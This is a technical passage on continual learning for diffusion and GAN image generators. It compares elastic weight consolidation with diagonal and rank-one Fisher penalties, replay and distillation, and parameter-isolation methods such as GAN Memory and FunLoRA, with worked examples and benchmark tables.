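EWC starts from a probabilistic view of training. Let $p(\theta\mid D)$ be the probability of the weights $\theta$ given the data $D$. Bayes' rule then splits the evidence from old and new data into separate terms:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}}\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on the new data. The old data appear only in the second term, so anyone who knew that term exactly could discard the old data and still get the result of joint training.

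Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it near $\theta^\star$, the weights at the end of the old training. The slope there is close to zero, which leaves a quadratic term:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^\star)^\top H(\theta-\theta^\star) + \text{constant}$$

Here $H$ is a curvature matrix like the one in the calculation for one training step. EWC estimates it with the Fisher information matrix

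$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[g\,g^\top\right]$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a single old example. This needs only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the step. If the model fits the old data well, $H$ is roughly $F$ times the number of old examples, plus a term for any prior belief about the weights. In practice the user replaces that number with an adjustable strength $\lambda$ and trains on

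$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\theta-\theta^\star)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^\star)$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

The formula can also be read as a penalty on the squared change in each old example's loss. For a move $\delta = \theta - \theta^\star$, the penalty equals $\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(g^\top\delta)^2]$, where $g^\top\delta$ is the first-order change in one old example's loss. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) derives EWC this way. The derivation requires no probability theory, which is convenient for diffusion models because their usual loss is only loosely related to a likelihood.

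When classes are added a second time, there are two sets of earlier weights on which a penalty could be centred. Kirkpatrick and colleagues allow one penalty per task, each centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár shows that this counts the earliest data twice. Suppose a single weight is best at 0 for the first task and at 1 for the second, and both tasks constrain it equally strongly. Training on the second task with the penalty leaves the weight at ½, which is the correct compromise. During the third task, separate penalties centred on 0 and ½ would pull it back toward ¼. Huszár's correction keeps one penalty, centred on the latest weights, and adds up the Fisher matrices from the earlier tasks.

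### What the diagonal leaves out

The Fisher matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. A modest image model with 37 million weights would need about 1.4 quadrillion entries, or about 5.6 petabytes of storage. EWC therefore usually keeps only the diagonal, one number $F_i$ per weight, and the penalty becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^\star)^2$. The discarded entries, which can be very important, describe how the effects of changing different weights interact.

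Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the old loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$. The loss is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. Every entry of the curvature matrix is 1, so its diagonal gives each weight an importance of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalties for two different moves from an optimum are as follows.

| Move in $(a, b)$ | True rise in old loss | Diagonal penalty | Full penalty |
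|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first move does no harm because the changes cancel, while the second does as much harm as any move of its length can. The diagonal penalty assigns both moves the same value, which is the average of the harm they do.

As a result, the diagonal penalty obstructs harmless learning and gives the old class too little protection when the new class conflicts with it. Start from $a = b = ½$ and suppose the new class needs $a - b = 2$, which the model could reach without changing the old output. The full penalty allows this, but the diagonal penalty stops the difference at 4/3. If the new class instead needs $a + b = 3$, in direct conflict with the old one, the full penalty holds the sum to 2, halfway between its old value of 1 and the new target, while the diagonal penalty lets it rise to 2.33.

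The full matrix in this example also takes little memory to store. It equals $uu^\top$ with $u = (1,1)$, so we only need to store the two numbers in $u$. A matrix of this form has rank one.

### L2, SI and MAS

Several other penalties differ from diagonal EWC mainly in how they measure importance. The L2 penalty gives every weight the same importance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on a network that classified handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently in each task. L2 slowed forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, whereas EWC slowed forgetting and still let it learn the second task. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in a replication of the same title and again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting while making the network only slightly worse at learning new tasks.

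Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, describe two more methods related to EWC. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) adds up how much each weight contributed to lowering the loss during training. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures how strongly the size of the network's output responds to each weight. Liu and Chang find that when a classifier already gets an old example right with high confidence, the gradient nearly vanishes, so EWC treats the weights behind that answer as unimportant. They also find that MAS avoids this problem but protects weights that produce large negative scores for wrong classes, even though those scores have almost no effect on the answer.

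Wiest compared several of these on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, split into ten tasks of twenty classes. A pretrained classifier ended with 28.1% accuracy after naive fine-tuning, 46.0% with MAS, 64.2% with diagonal EWC, 66.2% with a version of EWC that corrects for vanishing gradients, and 82.0% after joint training. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) reports that calculating the Fisher matrix exactly generally works better than the usual estimate from observed labels, and needs a weaker penalty.

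Vanishing gradients should affect a diffusion model less, because its noise predictions always contain some error. Wiest's measurements are consistent with this. In classification, the importance of individual examples under EWC varied more than a thousandfold, and the correction narrowed that range by more than a factor of ten. In a diffusion model trained on MNIST, the correction made little difference.

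### Why a diffusion model's Fisher matrix may be nearly rank one

Wang and colleagues argue that in diffusion models, as in the two-weight example, one direction holds most of the curvature. Their argument concerns the high-noise steps.

The first is about what the network has to learn. The best possible noise estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_t] = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

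and $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is close to zero at high noise. The estimate is then almost a scaled copy of the input, so a well-trained network mostly multiplies its input by a constant.

Wang and colleagues then assume that a network with such a simple task behaves like a linear map, multiplying its input by a matrix $A_\theta$. They base this on older work on autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. That work suggested that squared-error training pushes autoencoders towards a linear solution even when they contain nonlinear layers. Wang and colleagues expect the skip connections of a U-Net, which carry signals past some of its nonlinear layers, to help.

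The last part computes the gradients. If the target is $\gamma x$ for some constant $\gamma$, the gradient of the loss on one noisy image $x$ with respect to the matrix is proportional to

$$(A_\theta-\gamma I)\,x\,x^\top$$

Wang and colleagues replace $xx^\top$ with $\lVert x\rVert^2 I$. Every gradient then has the form $g = c(x)\,v$, where $v$ is $A_\theta - \gamma I$ flattened into a vector and only the scalar $c(x)$ depends on the image. The Fisher matrix is therefore $\mathbb{E}[c(x)^2]\,vv^\top$, which has rank one.

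That replacement is not valid in general. The cosine similarity of the exact gradients for two different images can be no larger than that of the images, which is typically about 0.03 for two independent 32-by-32 grey noise images. A freely adjustable linear map would therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients, which contradicts the claim. The conclusion does hold if training can adjust only the overall scale of the map. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and probably lies between these cases, so the evidence for a rank-one Fisher matrix has to come from measurement.

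### The check on a small model

Using MNIST, Wang and colleagues trained a U-Net small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in a graphics card's memory. They computed the gradients for 1,024 noisy images at nine noise levels, from step 100 to step 900.

Most of the gradients were nearly collinear with their mean, especially at the middle and high-noise steps. The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which measures the curvature in its strongest direction, was usually ten to a hundred times the second largest. The second was 2.2% of the first at step 700 and below 40% at step 100. The mean gradients at different steps also pointed in similar directions, so a single direction can be used for all steps.

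The diagonal approximated the matrix about as badly as all zeros would, with a relative error close to 1 at every step. This follows from the matrix's rank-one structure. When a single direction spreads evenly over $n$ weights, the diagonal holds only $1/n$ of the matrix's squared size.

The pattern was weaker in two smaller U-Nets, so it may be clearer in larger models. In a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, the top eigenvalue made up only about half of the total, against roughly 99% for the diffusion model at high noise. The autoencoder's share rose to about 85% when Wang and colleagues gave the part of its loss that is not squared error a thousandth of its original weight.

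### The rank-one penalty

The penalty needs only the mean gradient $\mu_k$ at the end of each task $k$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k c_k\left(\mu_k^\top(\theta-\theta_k^\star)\right)^2, \qquad c_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_k^\top g)^2\right]}{\lVert\mu_k\rVert^4}$$

The number $c_k$ scales the penalty to match the measured curvature along $\mu_k$. Each task requires storing the vector $\mu_k$, which has one entry per weight, and two numbers, $c_k$ and $\mu_k^\top\theta_k^\star$.

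The mean gradient used in this recipe is the gradient of the old loss itself, which is zero at an exact minimum, so the method relies on training stopping slightly short of that minimum. Later measurements in robot-control diffusion models make this less worrying. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* found a cosine similarity of 0.74 between the protected direction and the directions of strongest true curvature. Estimates from 2,000 and 20,000 samples had a similarity of 0.96.

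### Results on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested both penalties with and without generative distillation. They split MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and 32-pixel ImageNet into twenty tasks of fifty classes each. The first four columns give average FID. The last two break down the ImageNet result into forgetting and the average FID across tasks, with each task measured just after the model learned it.

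| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet forgetting | ImageNet just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 | – | – |
| Naive fine-tuning | 102.6 | 104.0 | 115.4 | 265.9 | 67.9 | 198.0 |
| Diagonal penalty | 62.2 | 99.9 | 128.6 | 86.1 | 34.2 | 51.9 |
| Rank-one penalty | 65.2 | 96.9 | 120.0 | 74.3 | 41.3 | 33.0 |
| Distillation | 10.1 | 19.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 46.2 | 22.8 |
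| Distillation + diagonal | 14.3 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 25.8 | 48.0 |
| Distillation + rank-one | 7.6 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 33.3 |

Adding the rank-one penalty to distillation improved FID on every dataset. On ImageNet, FID was still about four times as high as with joint training. Adding the diagonal penalty made FID worse on every dataset.

The last two columns show that the diagonal penalty worsened results by interfering with new learning. On ImageNet it reduced forgetting from 46.2 to 25.8, but it more than doubled the FID of newly learned tasks, from 22.8 to 48.0. The two-weight example predicts this effect for a penalty that also penalizes harmless weight changes. The rank-one penalty interfered much less with new learning.

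The comparison may still be unfair to the diagonal penalty. Wang and colleagues report a single strength, $\lambda = 15{,}000$, for all tasks, and a weaker diagonal penalty might have let the model learn the new classes better.

Protecting the two to five strongest directions, estimated with an iterative method, gave FIDs between 55.6 and 60.4 on CIFAR-10. This was better than distillation alone but worse than the 50.5 from protecting only the mean gradient direction. If the extra directions had almost no curvature, protecting them should have barely changed the FID, so the iterative estimates were probably poor.

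The rank-one penalty adds little training time. On ImageNet, training took about 64 hours with distillation alone and 70 with the penalty added. The penalty also seems to help more as the number of tasks grows. Average FID began to climb steeply at around the tenth task with distillation alone or with the diagonal penalty, but it rose gradually with the rank-one penalty.

### Why penalties failed on their own

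Without distillation, neither penalty came close to preserving the old classes on the three smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, both did worse than naive fine-tuning. On ImageNet, both look far better than naive fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model had an average FID of 198 even on classes it had just learned, so something besides forgetting had gone wrong.

Wang and colleagues blame disjoint optima, meaning that training on different tasks may lead to separate regions of good weights with no overlap. EWC assumes that some weights close to $\theta^\star$ suit the new classes too, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought likely because a large network has many equally good solutions. In the two-weight example, however, no point satisfies both $a+b=1$ and $a+b=3$, so a penalty can only produce a compromise that is wrong for both.

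For image classes, joint training reaches a good FID with all the classes in one network, so common solutions exist. They may be far from $\theta^\star$, where the quadratic approximation no longer describes the old loss. The penalty would then pull the model back towards $\theta^\star$ and provide no information about where a common solution lies. Replay does provide this information, because its gradient comes from the old task's loss at the model's current weights.

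The rank-one penalty is also weak on its own because it protects only one direction per task and leaves millions of others free. If the argument about high noise is right, that direction mostly affects how the model outputs a scaled copy of its input, which is much the same for every class. The information that distinguishes a dog from a truck is in the small correction $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]$, which may depend on other directions.

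EWC without replay also did badly on MNIST generation in the four-dataset benchmark described earlier. It did better in Wiest's diffusion experiment, where a class-conditional model learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, without replay. The final average denoising error was 0.0676 with naive fine-tuning and 0.0296 with diagonal EWC, and with EWC the error on the first pair did not rise.

So a diagonal penalty can work for one small addition. But Wiest chose the penalty's strength, 900,000, using the same scores the paper reports, and an owner without the old data could not do that. The experiment also measured denoising error, which can miss forgetting, rather than the generated images.

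### Trust-region continual learning

*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* takes up the combination of replay and penalty again. In optimisation, a trust region is a neighbourhood within which an approximation is reliable enough to act on. Here it is the set of weights for which the EWC penalty stays below some limit. The training objective is

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta-\theta_i^\star)^\top F_i\,(\theta-\theta_i^\star)$$

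where $\beta$ sets the weight of replay. In the experiments the replay term is generative distillation and each $F_i$ is the rank-one estimate, so the method is essentially that of Wang and colleagues. What the paper adds is a theoretical interpretation, new datasets and a measurement of how fast old classes come back.

The theory links the objective to meta-learning, which trains a model so that it can learn further tasks quickly. One well-known method, MAML, looks for weights that perform well on a task after one more gradient step on it. Let $\delta_i = \theta - \theta_i^\star$ be the distance moved since task $i$. If the model is still near $\theta_i^\star$, the gradient of the old loss is about $F_i\delta_i$, and the two methods' gradients for an old task are approximately

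$$\text{replay and penalty: } (\beta+\lambda)\,F_i\,\delta_i \qquad\quad \text{MAML: } (1-\alpha\rho_i)\,F_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of MAML's extra step and $\rho_i$ is the single nonzero eigenvalue of $F_i$. The two vectors point in the same direction as long as $\alpha\rho_i$ is below 1. In the robot-control models, their measured cosine similarity averaged 0.83.

The link to MAML is real, but it doesn't explain why adding a penalty helps. With $\lambda = 0$, the first expression still points in the same direction, so replay alone resembles MAML just as closely. The penalty's advantage must come from something the approximation leaves out.

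Another measurement in the paper gives a better explanation. The gradient from replayed data initially had a similarity of 0.92 with the gradient from real old data, but this had dropped to 0.28 by the eighth to tenth tasks, so replay no longer represented the original tasks well. The penalty doesn't deteriorate this way because its direction stays fixed after each task. With the penalty, the weights moved about 7.5 times less along the first task's protected direction than with replay alone.

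### Results on 500 ImageNet classes

For images, the paper used a U-Net with 37 million weights and 500 ImageNet classes at 32 pixels, split into ten tasks of fifty classes each. Two methods in the table, FTML and VR-MCL, use explicit meta-learning, both with generated images of old classes. The last column comes from an extra run with the tasks in a different order.

| Method | Average FID | FID forgetting | Average FID, shuffled order |
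|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 86.2 | 50.4 | 91.4 |
| Rank-one penalty | 77.2 | 41.2 | 77.8 |
| Distillation | 53.4 | 18.2 | 57.5 |
| Distillation + rank-one | 44.5 | 10.6 | 42.6 |
| FTML | 172.5 | 128.5 | 155.6 |
| VR-MCL | 142.2 | 96.6 | 146.3 |

The combination was best in both orders. Its lead of 8.9 points in the original order is not conclusive by itself, because the standard error for distillation was 6.0 over three runs, but its lead was even larger in the second order. Unlike in the twenty-task experiment, the penalty did not make new classes harder to learn. Subtracting forgetting from average FID gives 33.9 for the combination and 35.2 for distillation alone.

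The explicit meta-learning methods did worse than naive fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to their extra gradient step, which also uses flawed generated images, so the errors in those images affect training twice.

The gain was smaller on ten robot-manipulation tasks, where the combination succeeded in 88.3% of trials, compared with 85.3% for distillation and under 18% for the penalty alone. The gain also depended on the penalty's strength. The best value, 12, gave a higher success rate than replay alone, but 5 and 20 gave slightly lower rates than no penalty.

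### How quickly do old classes come back?

To test how quickly a partly forgotten task recovers, the paper tracked the first task's FID while the model trained on each of the nine later tasks, and counted the updates until the FID returned to within 10%, 20% or 30% of its original value. The model received no real images of the first task during this training. The table shows the number of task changes, out of nine, after which the FID returned to within each margin.

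| Method | Within 10% | Within 20% | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Rank-one penalty | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Distillation | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Distillation + rank-one | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The combination always brought the FID back within 30%, in at most 55 updates. At the strictest margin, it did no better than naive fine-tuning. Naive fine-tuning did surprisingly well here because the first task and several later ones consist mostly of animals, so training on those later tasks happened to restore some of the first.

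Some of these recoveries took only two updates, which may mean that the FID had hardly left the margin. The first task was also a favourable case, because the fourth and sixth tasks never got back to within even 30% of their original FID under the combined method, and the fifth and ninth recovered faster with distillation alone.

The main limit given in the paper is that the method assumes weights suited to all the tasks lie near those that suited the first. If the tasks are very different, those weights may be far away, and staying close to the old ones then helps less.

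### Independent tests and transformers

All three people who wrote the trust-region paper also worked on the original rank-one paper, so it extends the result but doesn't test it independently. Wiest's work is independent but covers only diagonal penalties. Nobody outside the original group appears to have compared rank-one and diagonal penalties on a diffusion model while tuning the strength of each separately.

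The image experiments all used U-Nets. The robot-control model was also a U-Net, with some attention layers, so the agreement between protected and true curvature directions does not come purely from convolution. Still, a diffusion transformer relies mainly on attention and lacks a U-Net's long skip connections. Wang and colleagues leave open which parts of an architecture make their linearity assumption more or less likely to hold.

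The closest evidence on transformers comes from medical imaging and concerns ordinary EWC. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) combined a transformer that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional brain scans with a diffusion transformer that generates them, in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*. They trained the model in sequence on scans of healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and tumours. They measured in decibels how accurately it reconstructed earlier kinds of scan. A drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

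After the tumour stage, the model with EWC scored 10.1, 8.3 and 13.2 decibels on the three earlier groups, while a method that freezes selected modules scored 25.6, 18.5 and 19.3. The largest loss was 10.2 decibels with EWC and 5.9 with plain sequential training, so by this measure the penalty made forgetting worse. On structural similarity, however, EWC did slightly better than both other methods.

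This is weak evidence about adding classes, because the scores measure reconstruction rather than generation and the new data came from new patient groups. But it suggests that a penalty can fail badly when the new data differ sharply from the old.

Before relying on the rank-one assumption, the owner of a diffusion transformer could check it by comparing the gradients of a few hundred noisy images with their mean at several noise levels. This check requires no Fisher matrix and no training. If the gradients point in many different directions, a single protected direction will miss most of the curvature.

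## Can new classes have their own parameters?

Parameter isolation freezes the trained network and gives each new class, or each batch of new classes, its own weights. This prevents any change to the weights that old classes use, whereas a penalty only discourages such changes.

### What freezing guarantees

The model's output for class $c$ is $\epsilon(x_t, t;\,\theta, \phi_c)$, where $\theta$ is the shared trunk and $\phi_c$ holds the weights that only class $c$ uses. If training on a new class changes only $\phi_{\text{new}}$, the output for every old class stays exactly the same at every noise level and for every input. The sampler therefore produces the same images of the old classes as before from the same random noise.

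This holds only if everything else an old class uses stays the same, including the null-label row used in guided sampling. Batch-normalisation layers can also break the guarantee. They keep running averages of the signals that pass through them, and common software updates those averages during training even when the weights are frozen.

The model also needs the label at sampling, because the label determines which $\phi_c$ it uses. A classifier has to predict the label, so it can't use the label to choose its parameters. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) points out that even if a classifier's finished adapters (small sets of added weights) stay frozen, later tasks can change which of them the system selects.

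Freezing the trunk limits a new class to the quality the frozen features allow, and it keeps the old classes from improving with the new data. If the trunk renders feathers badly, training on a thousand photographs of a new bird will not improve the old birds. Freezing the null row probably does less harm, because guidance with the original model's no-label prediction usually improved fine-tuned models in the experiments described earlier.

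### How much to add

The smallest addition is one new row in the embedding table. *Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses this kind of addition, learning one embedding per class from a few images while keeping a large diffusion model frozen. It then generates more images of the class to help a classifier. It also trains a policy to select the reliable samples, so their quality presumably varies.

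The other options add weights inside the network. A convolution layer with 256 input channels and 256 output channels, for example, has one 3-by-3 filter for each pair of input and output channels, which makes 65,536 filters and 589,824 weights.

| What the new class or task gets | Numbers added in this layer | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| A new label vector only | 0 | 0% |
| A scale and a shift for each output channel | 512 | 0.09% |
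| A rank-one pair that rescales the filters | 512 | 0.09% |
| An ordinary rank-one LoRA | 2,560 | 0.43% |
| A scale and a shift for each filter | 131,072 | 22% |
| A separate copy of the layer | 589,824 | 100% |

At 512 parameters per class, 1,152 new classes would need as many parameters as the layer has. With a scale and a shift for each filter, five new classes would need more than the layer has.

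### Restyling a frozen GAN

*GAN Memory with No Forgetting* uses a scale and a shift for each filter. Its base is a GAN trained only on photographs of faces. For each new task, it replaces every frozen filter $W$ with

$$\hat W = \Gamma \odot \frac{W - M}{S} + B$$

where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights within each filter, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and training adjusts only $\Gamma$, $B$ and some small bias vectors. The formula keeps the shape of each filter and gives it a new mean and spread.

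That was enough to turn the face generator into a generator of flowers, cathedrals or brain scans. It gave a better FID than fine-tuning the whole GAN on the same data, with about a fifth as many trainable weights. According to the paper, this is because the new datasets were too small to train good filters. The learned scales mainly changed texture and structure, the shifts changed colour, and the biases helped with small local objects such as tumours.

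Each task adds 10.6 million weights to a frozen base of 52.2 million. In the version that takes labels, the classes in a task share scales and shifts, and each class has only its own bias vector, so adding one class alone takes nearly as many new weights as adding several together.

To use fewer weights, the method can store $\Gamma$ and $B$ as low-rank matrices and reuse components from earlier tasks. In a test on six kinds of butterfly, added one at a time, the first needed 3.8 million weights and the sixth only 0.3 million. Compression hardly changed the average FID (32.1, compared with 31.9 without it), but the sixth kind's FID worsened from 40.0 to 49.3. *EndoFSA* (2026), which adapts a generator of normal endoscopy images to abnormal ones, makes every scale and shift matrix rank one from the start.

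### Building new classes from old ones

A new class often resembles classes that the model already knows. Shahbazi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Conditional GAN Transfer with Knowledge Propagation across Classes*, used this to add classes to a GAN in which each class has its own scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ in the normalisation layers. They build the new values in layer $l$ from those of the $N$ old classes:

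$$\gamma_l^{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} s_{l,k}\,\gamma_l^{k}$$

The shifts have a similar formula with separate scores. Each layer has its own learned scores $s_{l,k}$, so a new animal can take its overall shape from one old class and its colour from another. Training also adjusts a single copy of the old values, shared by all the new classes, and adds a small correction for each class. After training, the program keeps only the finished scales and shifts.

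The table shows FID for adding classes to a GAN trained on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The generator's other weights are frozen in the last two columns.

| New classes × images in each | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning the whole GAN | Frozen, values learned afresh | Frozen, values built from old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 600 | 25.4 | 27.7 | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| 20 × 100 | 81.9 | 48.7 | 40.7 | 40.0 |
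| 10 × 600 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 30.0 |
| 10 × 100 | 83.7 | 64.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |

Freezing helps most when data are scarce. With 100 images per class, both frozen versions beat fine-tuning by 8 to 10 points. With 12,000 images in total, a new GAN trained from scratch did best.

Building on old classes hardly changed FID here, but it made training more than four times faster on average. It improved FID more, from 85.9 to 71.1, when Shahbazi and colleagues added five kinds of scene to a GAN trained on ImageNet.

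Combining the old classes was not enough on its own. Without the corrections and the adjusted copy, FID on the scenes was 96.3, worse than when the values were learned from scratch. *Piggyback GAN* (2021) addresses the same limit by building most of a new task's filters from old ones but leaving a small share free, because reused filters cannot capture the key differences between tasks.

The same experiments show roughly how much freezing worsens FID. When Shahbazi and colleagues went on to train the whole generator, FID improved from 71.1 to 65.5 on the scenes and from 85.9 to 68.9 on twenty kinds of animal face. However, training the whole generator removes the protection that freezing gives the old classes.

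For the ImageNet version, Shahbazi and colleagues also found that they had to fine-tune the linear layers that feed random noise into the normalisation values. The old classes use those layers too, so their images stay the same only if the owner keeps the original layers for those classes.

### FunLoRA

Enescu and Sahbi's FunLoRA reduces the added weights to about 10,000 per class. It uses a flow-matching model with a U-Net. It trains the whole network on the first task, and after that it trains only class-specific weights.

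For each class $y$ and each adapted convolution layer, the method learns a column $A_y$ with one number per output channel and a row $B_y$ with one number per input channel. Their product gives one number per filter:

$$F_y = A_y B_y, \qquad W_y = W_0 \odot F_y$$

The filter from input channel $j$ to output channel $i$ is multiplied by $a_i b_j$, so all nine of its weights grow or shrink together.

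In this plain form, the pair can only scale whole channels. Multiplying every filter by $a_i b_j$ has the same effect as multiplying each input channel by $b_j$ before the convolution and each output channel by $a_i$ after it, so the pair cannot strengthen one filter without affecting others. Independent control over filters needs a matrix $F_y$ of higher rank.

FunLoRA raises the rank without adding more columns and rows, by applying several functions to the same pair:

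$$F_y = \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\alpha_i\, f_i(A_y, B_y)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are learned, and the experiments use $p = 10$. A small example shows why this works. Let $A = (1,2)$ and $B = (1,2)$. The product, its element-wise square and their sum are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&4\\4&16\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&6\\6&20\end{pmatrix}$$

In each of the first two matrices, the second row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is one. The second row of their sum is not a multiple of its first row, so the sum has rank two.

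Enescu and Sahbi tried three kinds of function. Circular shifts rotate the entries of $A_y$ and $B_y$ by $i$ places before multiplying them. Powers raise each entry of the product to the power $i$. Cosines replace each entry $x$ of the product with $\cos(\omega_i x)$, where training can also adjust the frequency $\omega_i$. Ten shifts or ten powers can give a rank of at most ten. A cosine is an infinite sum of powers, so even one cosine can exceed rank one. The ten cosines together reached a rank of 15 in some layers. The powers reached a rank of only 4, because high powers of small numbers are close to zero.

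Higher rank did not reliably give better results. On CIFAR-100, the shifts always reached rank 10 but led to the lowest accuracy, 56.2%. The plain product got 58.8%, and cosines with learned frequencies did best with 60.1%. The cosine's lead is only about twice the typical variation between runs.

### Which layers matter

The U-Net has 65 convolution layers. In a shorter training run, adapting all of them took 34,054 weights per class and gave an accuracy of 60.5%. Adapting only layers 40 to 54, in the half of the network that enlarges the image again, took 9,728 weights and gave 58.1%.

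Enescu and Sahbi first ranked the layers by how far $A_y$ and $B_y$ moved from their starting value of 1. Layers 25 to 44 ranked highest, but adapting only those layers gave 53.4% and used more weights. The later layers also receive detail from the first half of the U-Net through its direct connections, so adjusting them can compensate for leaving earlier layers unchanged. How far a layer's weights move when all layers are adapted is therefore a poor guide to which layers to adapt for a new class.

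### Results against replay and joint training

Enescu and Sahbi judge the generator mainly through a classifier. After every task but the first, the generator produces images of every class seen so far, and they train a new classifier on those images alone. The table shows the classifier's final accuracy on real images, in percent. Column headings give the number of tasks and the classes in each.

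| Source of training images | CIFAR-10, 5 × 2 | CIFAR-100, 5 × 20 | CIFAR-100, 10 × 10 | ImageNet-100, 5 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images of all classes | 93.9 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| Joint training of the generator | 90.6 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary label input only | 52.2 | 35.1 | – | 29.9 |
| Plain generative replay | 59.0 | 28.3 | 15.9 | 23.9 |
| JDCL, the best replay method | 83.7 | 48.0 | 29.0 | 54.5 |
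| Scale and shift per channel | 82.9 | 58.2 | – | 56.6 |
| FunLoRA | 84.0 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| FunLoRA, trunk pretrained on COCO | 86.3 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 62.7 |

The third row adds no adapter weights, so it presumably shows how well new label vectors work with a frozen trunk. They fall far short on all three datasets.

Most of the improvement over that row comes from having some class-specific weights in the convolution layers. Simple scales and shifts get within two points of FunLoRA. In one case, the location of the weights mattered more than their number. A LoRA on the attention layers used 75,260 weights per class on ImageNet-100, more than five times as many as FunLoRA, but reached only 16.7%. Enescu and Sahbi say there was too little data for attention layers to learn patterns that carry over between tasks.

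FunLoRA beats the replay methods in every column, narrowly on CIFAR-10 and by wide margins elsewhere. However, the replay methods use diffusion models and larger networks. Testing a replay method with FunLoRA's flow-matching model would show how much of the lead comes from freezing.

Eighty new classes added only 0.80 million weights on CIFAR-100 (2.2% of the original network) and 1.09 million on ImageNet-100 (1.2%). Enescu and Sahbi give the maximum as 2.3%. One class's weights take as much space as 13 stored CIFAR images. Cutting each class's weights to the size of one image lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 51.0%.

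Classifier accuracy is an indirect measure of a generator's quality, and it depends on how many images the generator supplies. Generating ten times as many images raised FunLoRA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.1% to 67.9%. Joint training reached 64.5%, but without the tenfold increase in images, so the comparison doesn't show that FunLoRA is the better generator.

Enescu and Sahbi also report FID, which gives the same ranking. On CIFAR-100, FunLoRA scored 8.6 and JDCL 39.9, and on CIFAR-10 they scored 14.2 and 32.1. They report no FID for joint training, so the remaining loss in image quality is unknown.

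### Adding whole networks

The most resource-intensive option is to give new data its own network. *Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Learning for Lifelong Generative Modelling* (Ye, Bors and Zhang, 2025) does this for images that arrive in a stream, where each batch appears only once and the boundaries between tasks are unmarked. Its Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Model is a collection of separate diffusion models, called components. Only the newest component trains, on a buffer of recent images, while the others stay frozen.

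Without task boundaries, the program needs a rule for when to add a component. Each component keeps a few of its own images for comparison. When the buffer is full, the program does the following:

1. Take a batch of new images and the images stored for each component.
2. Treat each image $x$ as a Gaussian centred at $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x$ with variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$, which is what the image becomes after a few steps of added noise.
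3. For each component, average a distance $D$ between the Gaussians of its images and those of the new ones.
4. If even the closest component is at a distance of $\gamma$ or more, freeze the current component, empty the buffer and start a new one.

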